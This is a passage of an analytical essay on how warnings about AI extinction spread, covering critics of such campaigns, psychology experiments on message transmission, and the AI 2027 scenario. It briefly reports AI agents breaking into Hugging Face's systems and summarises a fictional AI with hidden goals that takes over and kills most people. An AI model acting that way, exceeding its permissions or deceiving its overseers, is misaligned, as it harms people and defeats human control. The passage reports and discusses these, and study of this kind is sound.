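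Leicht also expects the movement to damage people who make the argument carefully. Few outsiders know the expert debate, so the protesters would become the public face of AI safety, and opponents would blame the whole field for the protesters' worst behaviour. The movement could also weaken existing support. Leicht says 99 senators voted down a proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025 because they believed the opposition to it was genuine. If AI safety funders had organised that opposition, supporters of the ban could have called it manufactured. He would rather see separate groups with narrow concerns, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

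People seem to use failed or exaggerated warnings against later ones. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, calling the notion of imminent AGI harmful and "effectively proven wrong". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks. The 22-word statement on extinction gave no date, so a missed date could not refute it, but a casual listener might not notice the difference. The AI researcher Sara Hooker recalled in an interview with NDTV that Sam Altman had thought GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, too dangerous to release. These examples support the idea that a bad warning can discredit a better one, but they don't show that mass campaigns are to blame, since Altman and other insiders would have made their predictions anyway.

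### What people would believe if campaigners kept quiet

The usual reply is that the public will hear some version of the story even if careful people say nothing. In 1920, long before AI policy existed, Karel Čapek wrote a play in which robots wipe out humanity. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars about the stories people tell about AI. The scholars thought that most of these stories came from technology companies, the media and science fiction writers, and tended to present AI as either a menace or a miracle cure. They thought more realistic stories went unheard because they were less sensational. The study records what experts believe about public stories, not what the public believes, but it suggests that if campaigners wait for a better way to introduce the subject, people will already have formed ideas about AI from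 other sources.

Morris (2026), in *VET*, identifies four common narratives about AI, which she calls Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy, and worries that exaggerated positions threaten public understanding. If careful people stopped talking about catastrophe, the public would still hear hype, denial and the cruder versions of doom.

This reply works only if the campaign's version is better than the one people already have. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million. One video made with creators was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". People who see only the title learn nothing beyond what films about killer robots have already taught them. People who watch a long video may learn a good deal, and a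 creator who answers comments can correct some mistakes. The fidelity model is therefore a stronger objection to the title than to the size of the audience.

*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends that some campaigners reach ordinary people by going to town halls, unions, churches and discussion groups and talking to them as equals. This would satisfy all four of Vaughan's conditions without requiring the participants to be experts, but it would take a very long time to reach 1.6 million people.

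A fairly simple experiment could test the worry about accuracy. Researchers would recruit people who knew little about AI, show a popular extinction video to a random half of them, and give everyone the full argument three months later. If those who had seen the video understood the argument less well than the others, or dismissed it more readily, Vaughan and Leicht would be right about first impressions. If they understood it as well or better, the worry would be much weaker. The other half would also show what people believe about AI without a campaign. If most of them already pictured a robot uprising, a campaign could do little to make their ideas less accurate. Testing Leicht's prediction about movements would mean checking in a few years whether AI protest groups are still making outdated demands, and whether officials cite those groups when they reject advice from experts.

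### The distraction argument

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied within days in a statement published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They said the letter ignored harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including artists whose work companies had taken, gig workers, and people traumatised by filtering what AI systems produce.

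They also argue that a warning about "powerful digital minds" puts the blame on the machine rather than on the people at a company who chose to build and sell it. Such a warning makes the product sound more capable than it is, which encourages users to trust it too much. Gebru and her colleagues agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce.

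Others made the point about attention more directly. Sarah Myers West told reporters that a focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need", according to the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*. In an editorial that June, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. They added that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

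*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) proposed a test of sincerity for the people who signed the 22-word statement. It argued that if industry leaders really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. The test is fair for executives, but plenty of people who give the warning don't run a data centre. MIRI and ControlAI are asking for roughly what the paper said sincere leaders should do.

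### The argument after the summer of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, critics had two more events to explain. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Coxon's resignation had led the evening news to cover extinction.

Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are declaring their own work supremely important and worthy of enormous investment. Duran introduced an interview with Gebru, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), by asking whether the apocalyptic story was a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power. Bender told the BBC in May that such warnings were part of a pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).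 In Prospect, she objected that journalists treat people in the industry as the experts, whether they predict paradise or doom, and set critics apart as sceptics.

The computer scientist Cal Newport takes more account of the year's events in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, where he accepts that the Hugging Face attack did real damage. He thinks the agents were a fairly ordinary technology that OpenAI had made dangerous by adding features, removing restrictions and releasing them into a poorly secured environment. He thinks the people responsible were careless because they believed they were racing to build superintelligence, which he doubts they can build. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

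Newport's version is stronger than the sales-pitch version, partly because it doesn't require the insiders to be lying. His conversations with people connected to the companies convinced him that their belief is mostly sincere. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) similarly valued Coxon's posts as testimony about how people at the companies think. He believes, though, that a constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse.

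Newport's reaction is one case against the distraction argument, however. Newport is an influential sceptic who thought the employees' extinction warnings were absurd, but they made him more hostile to the industry. He called them the "last straw" that led him to advocate intervention against the employees' companies.

Seymour is right that the talk of extinction hasn't hurt business, but this is weak evidence that it helps, since investors might have paid for useful products anyway. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes a claim that is easier to check, that political energy in the United States, Britain and the European Union focuses on speculative future systems. Its examples include American reporting requirements for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, and a British institute concerned with extreme risks. The European example is less convincing, because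 the EU's AI Act deals with present harms as well as risks from the most capable models.

### Price's argument for a low bar

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, wrote the fullest reply to the *Nature* editorial, first with Matthew Connelly and then alone. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) starts from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A hospital's emergency room admits many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing one is so dangerous. Price argues that wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction would likewise be much worse than wrongly investigating it, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss it. He thinks *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to meet that burden.

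Price's cautionary example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that the seals on its booster rockets could fail in cold weather, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers there put it at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill eight billion people, Price suggests commercial aviation's record of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

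Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who supported Coxon, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%. That is more than a million times Price's limit. Even if Hubinger's figure is a thousand times too high, the risk is still about a thousand times the limit. The comparison is loose, because Price's limit is per flight and Hubinger's estimate is per decade, but changing the units would hardly close a gap that large.

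An obvious objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could then block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Price replies that Pascal's mugging involves tiny probabilities, and that the probabilities experts have claimed for AI are far from tiny. But this makes his argument depend on those experts. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* questions where their estimates come from and compares them to the speculative pitches start-ups make to investors. Price would answer that rough expert judgement is often all there is, and that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to draw on either. But those engineers had designed the part that failed, and Price concedes that AI researchers have a less direct connection to a future danger.

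Even so, the objections lower the estimate of the risk without showing that it is negligible. The Talking Points Memo writer, who has little patience with the percentages, also thinks critics are too quick to dismiss the warnings as scaremongering. Price advises ignoring attacks on the people giving a warning unless the attacks bear on their credibility. A commercial motive is a much stronger reason to discount an executive who is raising money than to discount Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak more freely.

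Price's argument shows that governments, scientific journals and experts should investigate the risk, but it doesn't show that millions of people should hear about it in a video. Someone could accept all of it and still agree with Leicht. Price also recommends that one community work on both extinction risk and present harms, rather than letting the first displace the second, though he admits that time and money are limited. AlgorithmWatch, a group that works mainly on current problems, holds a similar position. It takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to the outsized attention that superintelligence receives. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with today's problems could also help to prevent extinction.

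Researchers could test the charge of distraction by comparing the amount of news coverage, legislative hearings and enforcement cases about labour, privacy and chatbots before and after a surge of extinction coverage, such as the one in September 2026. If these fell while other subjects saw no similar fall, that would support Gebru and Myers West. If they held steady or rose, the claim that one concern crowds out the other would be wrong, at least for institutions. A later section describes experiments that test the same claim on individual readers.

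Testing Newport's doubt about superintelligence requires different evidence. AI incidents over the next few years will fit his forecast if they still seem to result from negligence and ordinary precautions would have prevented them. An AI system that kept operating and spreading despite a determined effort to shut it down would count heavily against his forecast. By Price's rule, though, several more years without such an incident would not justify dismissing the risk, just as earlier successful shuttle launches had not shown that the seals were safe in the cold.

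## What people pass on and what they remember

Vaughan and Arnold argued that an idea loses detail as its audience grows, but neither measured the loss. Psychologists have measured it in experiments using stories about a hospital outbreak, an antibacterial chemical and an abandoned child who shapes the landscape. None of these experiments tested a warning about AI, so their implications for AI warnings are predictions.

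### Retelling a story and sharing it

People have to remember a story to retell it, but not to share it online. In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Acerbi (2022) tested whether the same kinds of content do well in both cases.

In the first experiment, 1,080 people in Britain retold stories in transmission chains of three, each rewriting the text from memory as if telling a friend. The three stories were five or six sentences long, and each had two versions that differed in one detail. One story described an outbreak of disease at a fictional American hospital. In the disgusting version, the likely source was contaminated faeces in the toilets, while in the neutral version the disease could spread by touch. Another story came with or without a negative detail, and the third with or without a threatening one. Sixty chains started from each version. Coders then counted how many of about ten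 pieces of information, such as the hospital's name and the number of cases, survived each retelling.

Every set of chains lost information. People retained more of the story when it contained the negative detail (a regression coefficient of 0.126, where zero would mean no difference) or the threatening one (0.098). The disgusting detail made no reliable difference (0.040).

In the second experiment, 1,200 other people read one version of each story and said whether they would share it. Half answered about sharing anonymously on a large network such as Reddit, and half about sharing with friends. The table shows the results as odds, meaning the number of people who would share a story divided by the number who would not.

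| Detail added to the story | Retelling from memory | Sharing anonymously | Sharing with friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | More of the story survived | Odds about 1.9 times as high | Odds about 1.8 times as high |
| Threatening | More of the story survived | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Disgusting | No reliable difference | Odds about 30% lower | No reliable difference |

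Acerbi suggests that these biases are stronger in retelling because they work partly through memory, and people can share a story without remembering it. People deciding whether to share a story also consider how it will make them look and whether it matters to anyone they know. Participants were willing to share about 27% of the stories anonymously but only 18% with friends. If Acerbi is right, online sharing may favour striking content less than ordinary conversation does.

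However, the result for threats is not robust. The estimates for sharing were slightly positive and too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage. When Acerbi counted only the detail that differed between the versions, the threatening detail survived no better than the neutral one. The threat may have helped people remember the rest of the story without being especially memorable itself. The negative detail also changed its story more than the other two details did, which might explain why it did best. Participants only said what they would share, although earlier research found that such answers predict real sharing fairly well.

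Other studies also had mixed results. Bebbington and colleagues had already found that people in transmission chains are more likely to retain negative information. Eriksson and Coultas had found that people were more likely to choose to read, recall and pass on disgusting content, but Acerbi could not reproduce the advantage in retelling or sharing. Van Leeuwen and colleagues looked only at what people choose to pass on, and found limited support for a preference for negative or emotional content. Acerbi ran each of his experiments twice. When each run is counted separately, the version with the striking detail did better in four of six comparisons in retelling but only two of twelve in sharing.

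This suggests that the share count of an AI warning is a poor guide to what people say about it afterwards. A threatening story about an AI system that escapes its makers' control may do better in conversation than one would expect from its share count, because listeners remember more of it. A campaign that tests its videos only by counting shares would miss this.

### What survives a chain of conversations

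In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied longer chains in which people talked to each other. They gave the first person in each of 15 chains media articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, a widely used but controversial antibacterial agent. That person discussed it freely with a second, who talked to a third, and so on for up to ten people. The researchers identified 61 pieces of information in the conversations and tracked each down the chain.

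In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen of them reached the next conversation and only three reached the last, all in distorted form. People further down the chain added seven new pieces, two of which lasted to the end. The chains also became less alike. In the first conversations, an average of 53% of the information in one chain was missing from another, and by the tenth position the average was 87%.

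The overall tone lasted better than the facts. Speakers dropped positive statements about triclosan faster than negative ones, so the messages became shorter and proportionately more alarming. People who considered the chemical more dangerous tended to do this more, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners then moved towards the tone of what they had heard. Moussaïd and colleagues described this with an equation:

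new concern = old concern + s × (negative share of the message − old concern)

Concern runs from 0 to 1. The negative share is the proportion of negative statements among all positive and negative ones. The factor s is how strongly the message influences the listener, and was estimated at 0.45. Suppose, with invented figures, that a listener starts with a concern of 0.4 and hears a message with a negative share of 0.8. Their concern rises to 0.4 + 0.45 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.58. They are then likely to pass the message on in a slightly more negative form than they would have before.

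The researchers used this equation in computer simulations of longer chains. When everyone in a chain started with the same view, the message usually became strongly negative or strongly positive after 50 retellings, depending mainly on that view. Even a neutral message passed among neutral people could drift to either extreme by chance. But these results come from a model, and the real chains had at most ten people and varied a great deal.

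If conversations about AI work in the same way, one video could leave worried parents increasingly alarmed and programmers who enjoy using AI increasingly reassured. Both groups would lose most of the facts. That would partly support Vaughan's worry about accuracy, though it also suggests that a careful message would lose about as much when retold. But a person who hears about a video from a colleague can often look up the original, a possibility the simple chain leaves out.

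A later experiment suggests that frightened people don't always spread more fear. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, participants read six articles about triclosan, from sources that included Greenpeace and a cosmetics trade association, and then wrote a message about it for someone else. As the title reports, acute stress reduced how much people amplified the risk. But stress in a laboratory is not the same as fear of the danger under discussion, so the result is weak evidence of how a frightening video would spread.

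### Anger, awe and usefulness

In *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, Berger and Milkman (2011) examined what people had passed on instead of asking what they would pass on. Of the 6,956 articles that appeared on the *New York Times* home page between 30 August and 30 November 2008, one in five made the newspaper's list of most e-mailed articles. A computer program counted the positive and negative words in the articles, and human raters scored 2,566 of them for the emotions they evoked and for how useful, interesting and surprising they were.

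The table shows the estimated change in an article's probability of making the list when it scored one standard deviation above average on a given quality. The estimates control for factors including the article's length, its author's fame and how prominently the newspaper displayed it.

| Quality of the article | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| Anger | +34% |
| Awe | +30% |
| Practical usefulness | +30% |
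| Interest | +25% |
| Anxiety | +21% |
| Surprise | +14% |
| Positive tone | +13% |
| Sadness | −16% |

These changes are relative, so a 34% increase raises an article's chance of making the list from the average of 20% to about 27%.

Berger and Milkman think the difference between anger and sadness lies in physiological arousal, a readiness to act. Anger, anxiety and awe increase arousal, but sadness tends to make people passive. Their example of an article that angered people was about Wall Street bonuses, and one of their sad examples was about a person maimed on 9/11. They tested the explanation in small experiments. In one, 45 people read about an airline that damaged a band's guitars. In the version that made people angrier, the staff seemed not to care and the airline refused to pay. Readers of that version rated their likelihood of sharing it at 5.71 out of 7, compared with 3.37 for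 the milder version, and their higher arousal statistically accounted for the difference.

Acerbi compared negative stories only with neutral ones, so his result need not conflict with the advantage of positive articles. In the newspaper data, articles with positive or negative words were more likely to reach the list than unemotional articles, and positive words had the larger effect. In the Twitter study by Bakshy and colleagues, which Acerbi discussed in his earlier review of digital media, links that raters found more interesting and positive also produced larger cascades. The newspaper findings come from readers e-mailing articles, mostly to friends and relatives, in 2008. People who share short videos in 2026 may behave differently, especially where a platform's algorithm determines who sees what.

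The findings on emotion suggest that two extinction messages with the same content could spread very differently. A message that makes people angry with companies for taking the risk should spread further than one that leaves them sad about a future they cannot change. Warnings about reckless companies and harm to children have an advantage because they usually include someone to be angry with. The 22-word statement on extinction gives readers nobody to blame, which probably made them less likely to forward it in anger.

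Practical usefulness mattered almost as much as anger, and research on emergencies offers some support for its role. *COVID-19*, a paper on how official messages spread early in the pandemic, reports that in previous studies people more often shared messages that described how severe a threat was or told readers what to do. A parent can follow instructions for checking a child's chatbot settings the same evening. The extinction message gives an ordinary reader nothing comparable to do unless it includes a request, such as to call a particular number.

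### How much the speaker matters

Campaigners often rely on famous names. Prestige bias, the tendency to learn from people whom others respect, gives anthropologists a reason to think this should help. *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues, 2021) compared the effects of prestige and a story's content on memory.

Researchers commissioned two creation stories of about 850 words each and analysed results from 163 British and American participants. Each participant heard one story in a high-status English accent and the other in a low-status regional accent. After each story, participants played a memory game for about five minutes and then retold what they remembered. The researchers had divided the stories into about 270 short statements and classified them by content. On average, participants recalled 14.3% of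 the statements.

The prestigious accent raised the odds that a participant would recall a statement by a factor of 1.16, and information about survival raised them by a factor of 1.86. For a statement with a 14% chance of recall, these factors would raise the chance to about 16% and 23%. Social information and negative emotional information had larger effects than survival information. Statements that broke the ordinary rules of biology had the largest effect, a factor of 7.56, though the estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 14.6). Participants recalled about a third of these statements.

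Prestige mattered most clearly for basic social information and for plain statements with none of the special kinds of content. Berl and colleagues suggest that people may rely on the speaker's status when the content gives them little reason to pay attention. If so, a famous name would help a dry statement about AI policy more than a vivid story about a chatbot and a child. That may help explain why the signatures mattered so much to the 22-word statement.

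But an accent signals social status, not knowledge of computer science. Derex and colleagues report that people copy prestigious individuals only when prestige is a reliable sign of success, and prefer those who gained it in the relevant field. By that standard, Geoffrey Hinton should be a better messenger on AI than an actor with more followers. In the Twitter study, users with more followers tended to start larger cascades, but Acerbi points out that they already reached more people, so the result may have nothing to do with prestige. None of this shows how much Hinton's name changes what people believe about extinction, because remembering a statement is different from trusting the person who made it.

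### What makes a message memorable

The evidence is uneven for common advice on communication, which is to use concrete details, a clear story, one main idea, a small surprise and plenty of repetition.

The experiments give the strongest support to surprise, but only to one kind. Berl and colleagues found the large effect for violations of biology and no reliable effect for violations of physics or of how minds work. This matters for AI because a machine that wants things or tells lies seems mostly to violate how minds work, while one that reproduces or refuses to die is closer to a violation of biology. That classification is speculative, since the experiment used stories about mythical beings, which listeners knew were fiction. A surprising claim in a warning must also be believable, and this experiment did not measure belief.

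Berl and colleagues found that people were not reliably better at recalling statements that explained causes and effects. Whether a statement came early or late in the story made no difference either. But the study did not compare a well-ordered story with a jumbled one, so a clear chain of causes might still help people remember a whole argument, such as "companies train systems to pursue goals, and those systems then resist being switched off", even if the individual explanations are no easier to recall.

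It is harder to tell from these studies whether a warning should contain one idea or several. Participants who heard 270 short statements remembered about 39, and in the triclosan chain described above, more than half of the first speaker's information was lost at the next step. But neither study compared a message containing one argument with a message containing five, so neither shows that the shorter message works better. Someone who hears five arguments and remembers one may retain as much as someone who heard only that one, although the campaigner can't choose which argument people remember.

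Derex and colleagues cite an experiment that compared learning twice from one person with learning once from each of two people. Information was passed on better when it came from two people, though they don't report the size of the effect. For an AI campaign, this suggests that hearing a warning from a neighbour and a doctor could work better than hearing it twice from the same spokesperson, provided the neighbour and the doctor give roughly the same account.

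None of these experiments compared a concrete message with an abstract one, so they provide no effect size for concreteness. Concrete details may help, but people can forget them too. The outbreak story included a named hospital and a number of cases, and it still lost information at every step as people passed it along the chains.

Derex and colleagues report that social information survives transmission chains better than nonsocial information, and that details that fit a stereotype survive better than details that contradict it. A warning about an executive who ignored his own staff should therefore survive retelling better than one about a training method. If the same bias applies to stereotypes about machines, listeners will remember the parts of an AI warning that resemble killer-robot films and forget the parts that correct them. Large language models show many of the same biases when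 they summarise text, so a chatbot's summary of a long warning may already have changed it in these ways.

All of these effects are small compared with the differences between individual people and individual statements. In Berl and colleagues' best models, the types of content, the accent, and the measured features of the story and the participants together explained about 11% of the variation in recall. A campaigner who followed all the advice about message structure would still struggle to predict what a particular listener would remember.

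The delays were also very short. Berl and colleagues tested memory after about five minutes, and Acerbi's participants rewrote each story right after reading it. A campaign needs people to remember its message for weeks, until a vote or a conversation with a legislator. To measure that, researchers could show people different AI warnings, ask them a month later to describe the warning they saw in their own words, and compare the answers with the originals. They would also need a group that saw no warning, since people may hear about AI elsewhere during the month.

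### Why some ideas resist spreading

Some people in AI safety use the word "anti-meme" for an important idea that fails to spread even though it is neither complicated nor especially controversial. People agree with it and then go on talking and acting as before. One supposed example is that an AI system could be dangerous without being conscious. Campaigners say that explaining this often turns the conversation to whether AI is conscious. Another is that humanity has no guarantee of surviving. Films and religious stories about the end of the world usually leave some survivors or promise another world, so listeners may imagine a disaster with an aftermath when the speaker means human extinction.

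The pattern may be real, but the evidence for it is campaigners' impressions, and the label can give them an excuse for every failed explanation, since they can say that the idea resists being understood. A listener who nods and changes the subject may have understood the claim and thought it unlikely, or agreed out of politeness. Sperber's account of communication offers a simpler explanation for the conversations about consciousness. Listeners who know dangerous machines mainly from stories in which the machine wakes up will reconstruct what they hear as one of those stories.

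People may also remember an idea but find it awkward to pass on, as Heylighen noted. Acerbi gives the example of sexual content, which attracts people's attention although they may not want to share it. His participants were more reluctant to share stories with friends than with strangers, which fits this explanation, although he did not measure embarrassment directly. The same reluctance could keep people quiet about the extinction message even if they remember it well. If so, Soares's complaint that speakers sound ashamed of the subject would apply to ordinary listeners as well as experts. Researchers could test this by asking people who had watched an extinction video what they remembered and whom they had told.

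### Why reassuring stories do well

Warnings about AI also compete with stories that make the same future seem acceptable. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit explains the appeal of these stories using predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. He argues that a clash between two of a person's beliefs creates tension much as a prediction error does, and that a reassuring story can relieve it.

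An AI engineer who knows the arguments that AI is dangerous can ease the tension between those arguments and their work by deciding that it is better for responsible people to build the technology first, or that the risk is not very high. A more extreme solution is to see AI systems as humanity's children, who deserve to inherit the world. Kulveit thinks people outside the industry feel other tensions, including grief at becoming obsolete, a wish to be on the winning side and a long-standing belief that technology makes life better. A hopeful story about AI can ease all of these at once, while a warning makes most of them worse.

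People can relieve the same tension by opposing AI, which weakens this account. The engineer could resign, as Jacob Coxon did. Someone who has never worked on AI can join a protest without changing how they see themselves. Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people socially close to AI development, so his account predicts the beliefs of people in the industry better than those of the parents and voters most campaigns address.

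Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether reassurance or alarm prevails. In conversations about triclosan, people dropped the reassuring statements faster. But *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* (Shirado, 2022) found that false reassurance initially overwhelmed true warnings. Shirado placed 2,786 people in online groups of about 15 to play a game in which a disaster might strike at any moment. Players started each round with a dollar and could pay 50 cents to evacuate. One player in each group knew in advance whether the disaster was coming. In some groups, players could send their contacts a "safe" or "danger" signal, and they earned a little extra for each other player who made the right decision.

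In the first round, communication helped when there was no disaster. About 90% of players in the connected groups correctly stayed put, compared with 77% of those playing alone. When a disaster was coming, only about 20% of connected players evacuated, no more than among those playing alone, even though one person in every group knew it was coming.

This result may differ from the one for triclosan because players who believed a warning had to give up half their money, whereas people can talk about a chemical's dangers without giving up anything. The rules also favoured reassurance, because the players most convinced of the danger evacuated and could then no longer send signals. If the sacrifice explains the difference, people may readily repeat a frightening story about AI but still prefer a reassuring one when campaigners ask them to give up something valuable, such as a useful product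 or an economic advantage over China. That would make it harder for groups like ControlAI and MIRI to win support, because their demands involve unusually large sacrifices.

Groups in Shirado's experiment did learn, however. In some groups, players could change their contacts between rounds after seeing who had made the right decision. By the fourth round, "safe" signals still spread first in these groups, but true warnings followed soon after. The proportion who evacuated before a disaster rose by 47 percentage points over the four rounds, compared with 22 points among people playing alone. Players who had been through a disaster in the first round were also more likely to evacuate in the second, but only if they could communicate. People could learn from AI accidents in a similar way if the accidents were small enough to survive and it was clear afterwards who had warned accurately.

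## What vivid scenarios gain and what they cost in accuracy

A vivid scenario is a step-by-step story of how AI could cause a disaster. Someone unmoved by the phrase "loss of control" may still follow a story about a company, a theft and a bad decision. But each detail that makes the story easier to picture may also turn out to be wrong.

### Why detail makes a story more believable and less likely

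In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told students about an invented woman named Linda. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and had cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

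Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman tried the wording "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". With that wording, 57% still answered incorrectly, so the misreading explains some of the original result but not most of it.

Professional forecasters have also judged a detailed scenario more likely than a broader event that includes it. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of them how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. Adding the invasion made the event narrower, but it gave the second group a reason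 for the break.

Most AI scenarios have many more than two steps. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a story has eight: a company automates its own programming, a rival state steals the system, and so on to a catastrophe. Suppose also that each step is 80% likely if all the earlier ones have happened. Every step sounds probable, but the probability of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

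The combined probability falls below half at the fourth step. A reader who accepts each step may finish the story thinking it is likely, although the odds are about five to one against it.

Critics can misuse this calculation too, by treating the probability of one exact scenario as the probability of its outcome. If five other scenarios, each 5% likely, also end in catastrophe, and no two of the six can both happen, the chance of catastrophe is about 17% + 25%, or 42%.

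### How qualifications disappear

Scenario writers usually know this and add caveats, which have to survive retelling along with the story. Suppose a warning comes with three caveats, and each independently has a 70% chance of surviving each retelling. The probability that all three survive three retellings is then 0.7⁹, or about 4%.

| Retellings (invented figures) | All three caveats survive | No caveat survives |
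|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 3% |
| 2 | 12% | 13% |
| 3 | 4% | 28% |

The 70% is a guess, since the retelling experiments described earlier did not report caveats separately. The calculation also assumes that people drop each caveat independently. If all three were in one short sentence that people either repeated or left out whole, the chance of keeping all of them through three retellings would be 0.7³, or 34%. A single plain qualification may therefore do more good than several careful ones in different places.

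### *AI 2027* as a public message

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the story, a company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that gradually take over its own research. China steals one of OpenBrain's most advanced systems, which makes the company afraid to slow down. By the end of 2027, OpenBrain has an AI far better than the best humans at every mental task, and this AI secretly has goals of its own. Staff notice warning signs, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the race continues, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company pauses for a few months and switches to a safer design, and humanity survives.

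Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched an interview with two of the scenario's authors, according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours then made a video of the story, which had about 8.9 million views by the end of 2025. *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, the nonprofit's page for the video, notes that Vice President JD Vance claimed to have read the report. The BBC World Service also made a video about the scenario.

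None of the authors thought superhuman AI was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027. One of them, the blogger Scott Alexander, subtitled his launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about one future in five would go at least that quickly. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year and because "it would be annoying to change".

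The most likely year for an event can be well before the median year, by which the event is more likely than not to have happened. For example, a hypothetical forecast might give superhuman AI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, even though there is an 80% chance that it is wrong. The median is 2029, when the total probability passes 50%.

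The co-author Eli Lifland also qualified the deaths in the darker ending. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast, he put the chance that an AI hostile to human goals would kill everyone at under 50%. Many of his colleagues had put it close to 50% when they wrote the story. He thought such an AI might let people live because keeping them around would take few of its resources.

Someone who sums up *AI 2027* as "experts predict that AI will kill us all in 2030" has dropped three caveats. The dates were for a fast case, the ending was one of two, and the authors were unsure that a takeover would mean extinction. It is easy to make this mistake honestly, because people watched about 29% of the 80,000 Hours video on average, so most would have missed any qualification near the end.

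Lifland told AXRP that the title had helped focus people on dates more than the team expected. He thought the attention had mostly moved people in the right direction, towards believing superhuman AI could come soon. Some readers were annoyed to find that the year in the title was not the authors' median forecast.

### A critic's arithmetic

The authors published their forecasting models with the story, so critics could check them. The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal suggested that people may have taken the project so seriously because it combined a compelling story with seemingly rigorous research.

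One of titotal's main targets was a curve for the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The authors gave roughly 40% weight to the assumption that this length doubles faster and faster, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the time needed for all the doublings there could ever be is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

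The curve reaches tasks of infinite length in less than four years, wherever it starts. With these settings, the forecast would put AI that outperforms human programmers before the end of 2029 even if today's systems could only do tasks that take a nanosecond. titotal conceded that someone could defend the curve as a short-term approximation, but found no good evidence for choosing it.

Lifland accepted several of titotal's points and changed the model, but he disagreed that such exercises have little value. In July 2025, he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. He also credited another critic, Peter Johnson, with finding problems earlier. Both critics had equations to test, which a vague warning that AI might arrive "soon" would not have given them.

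### Whether the corrections travelled

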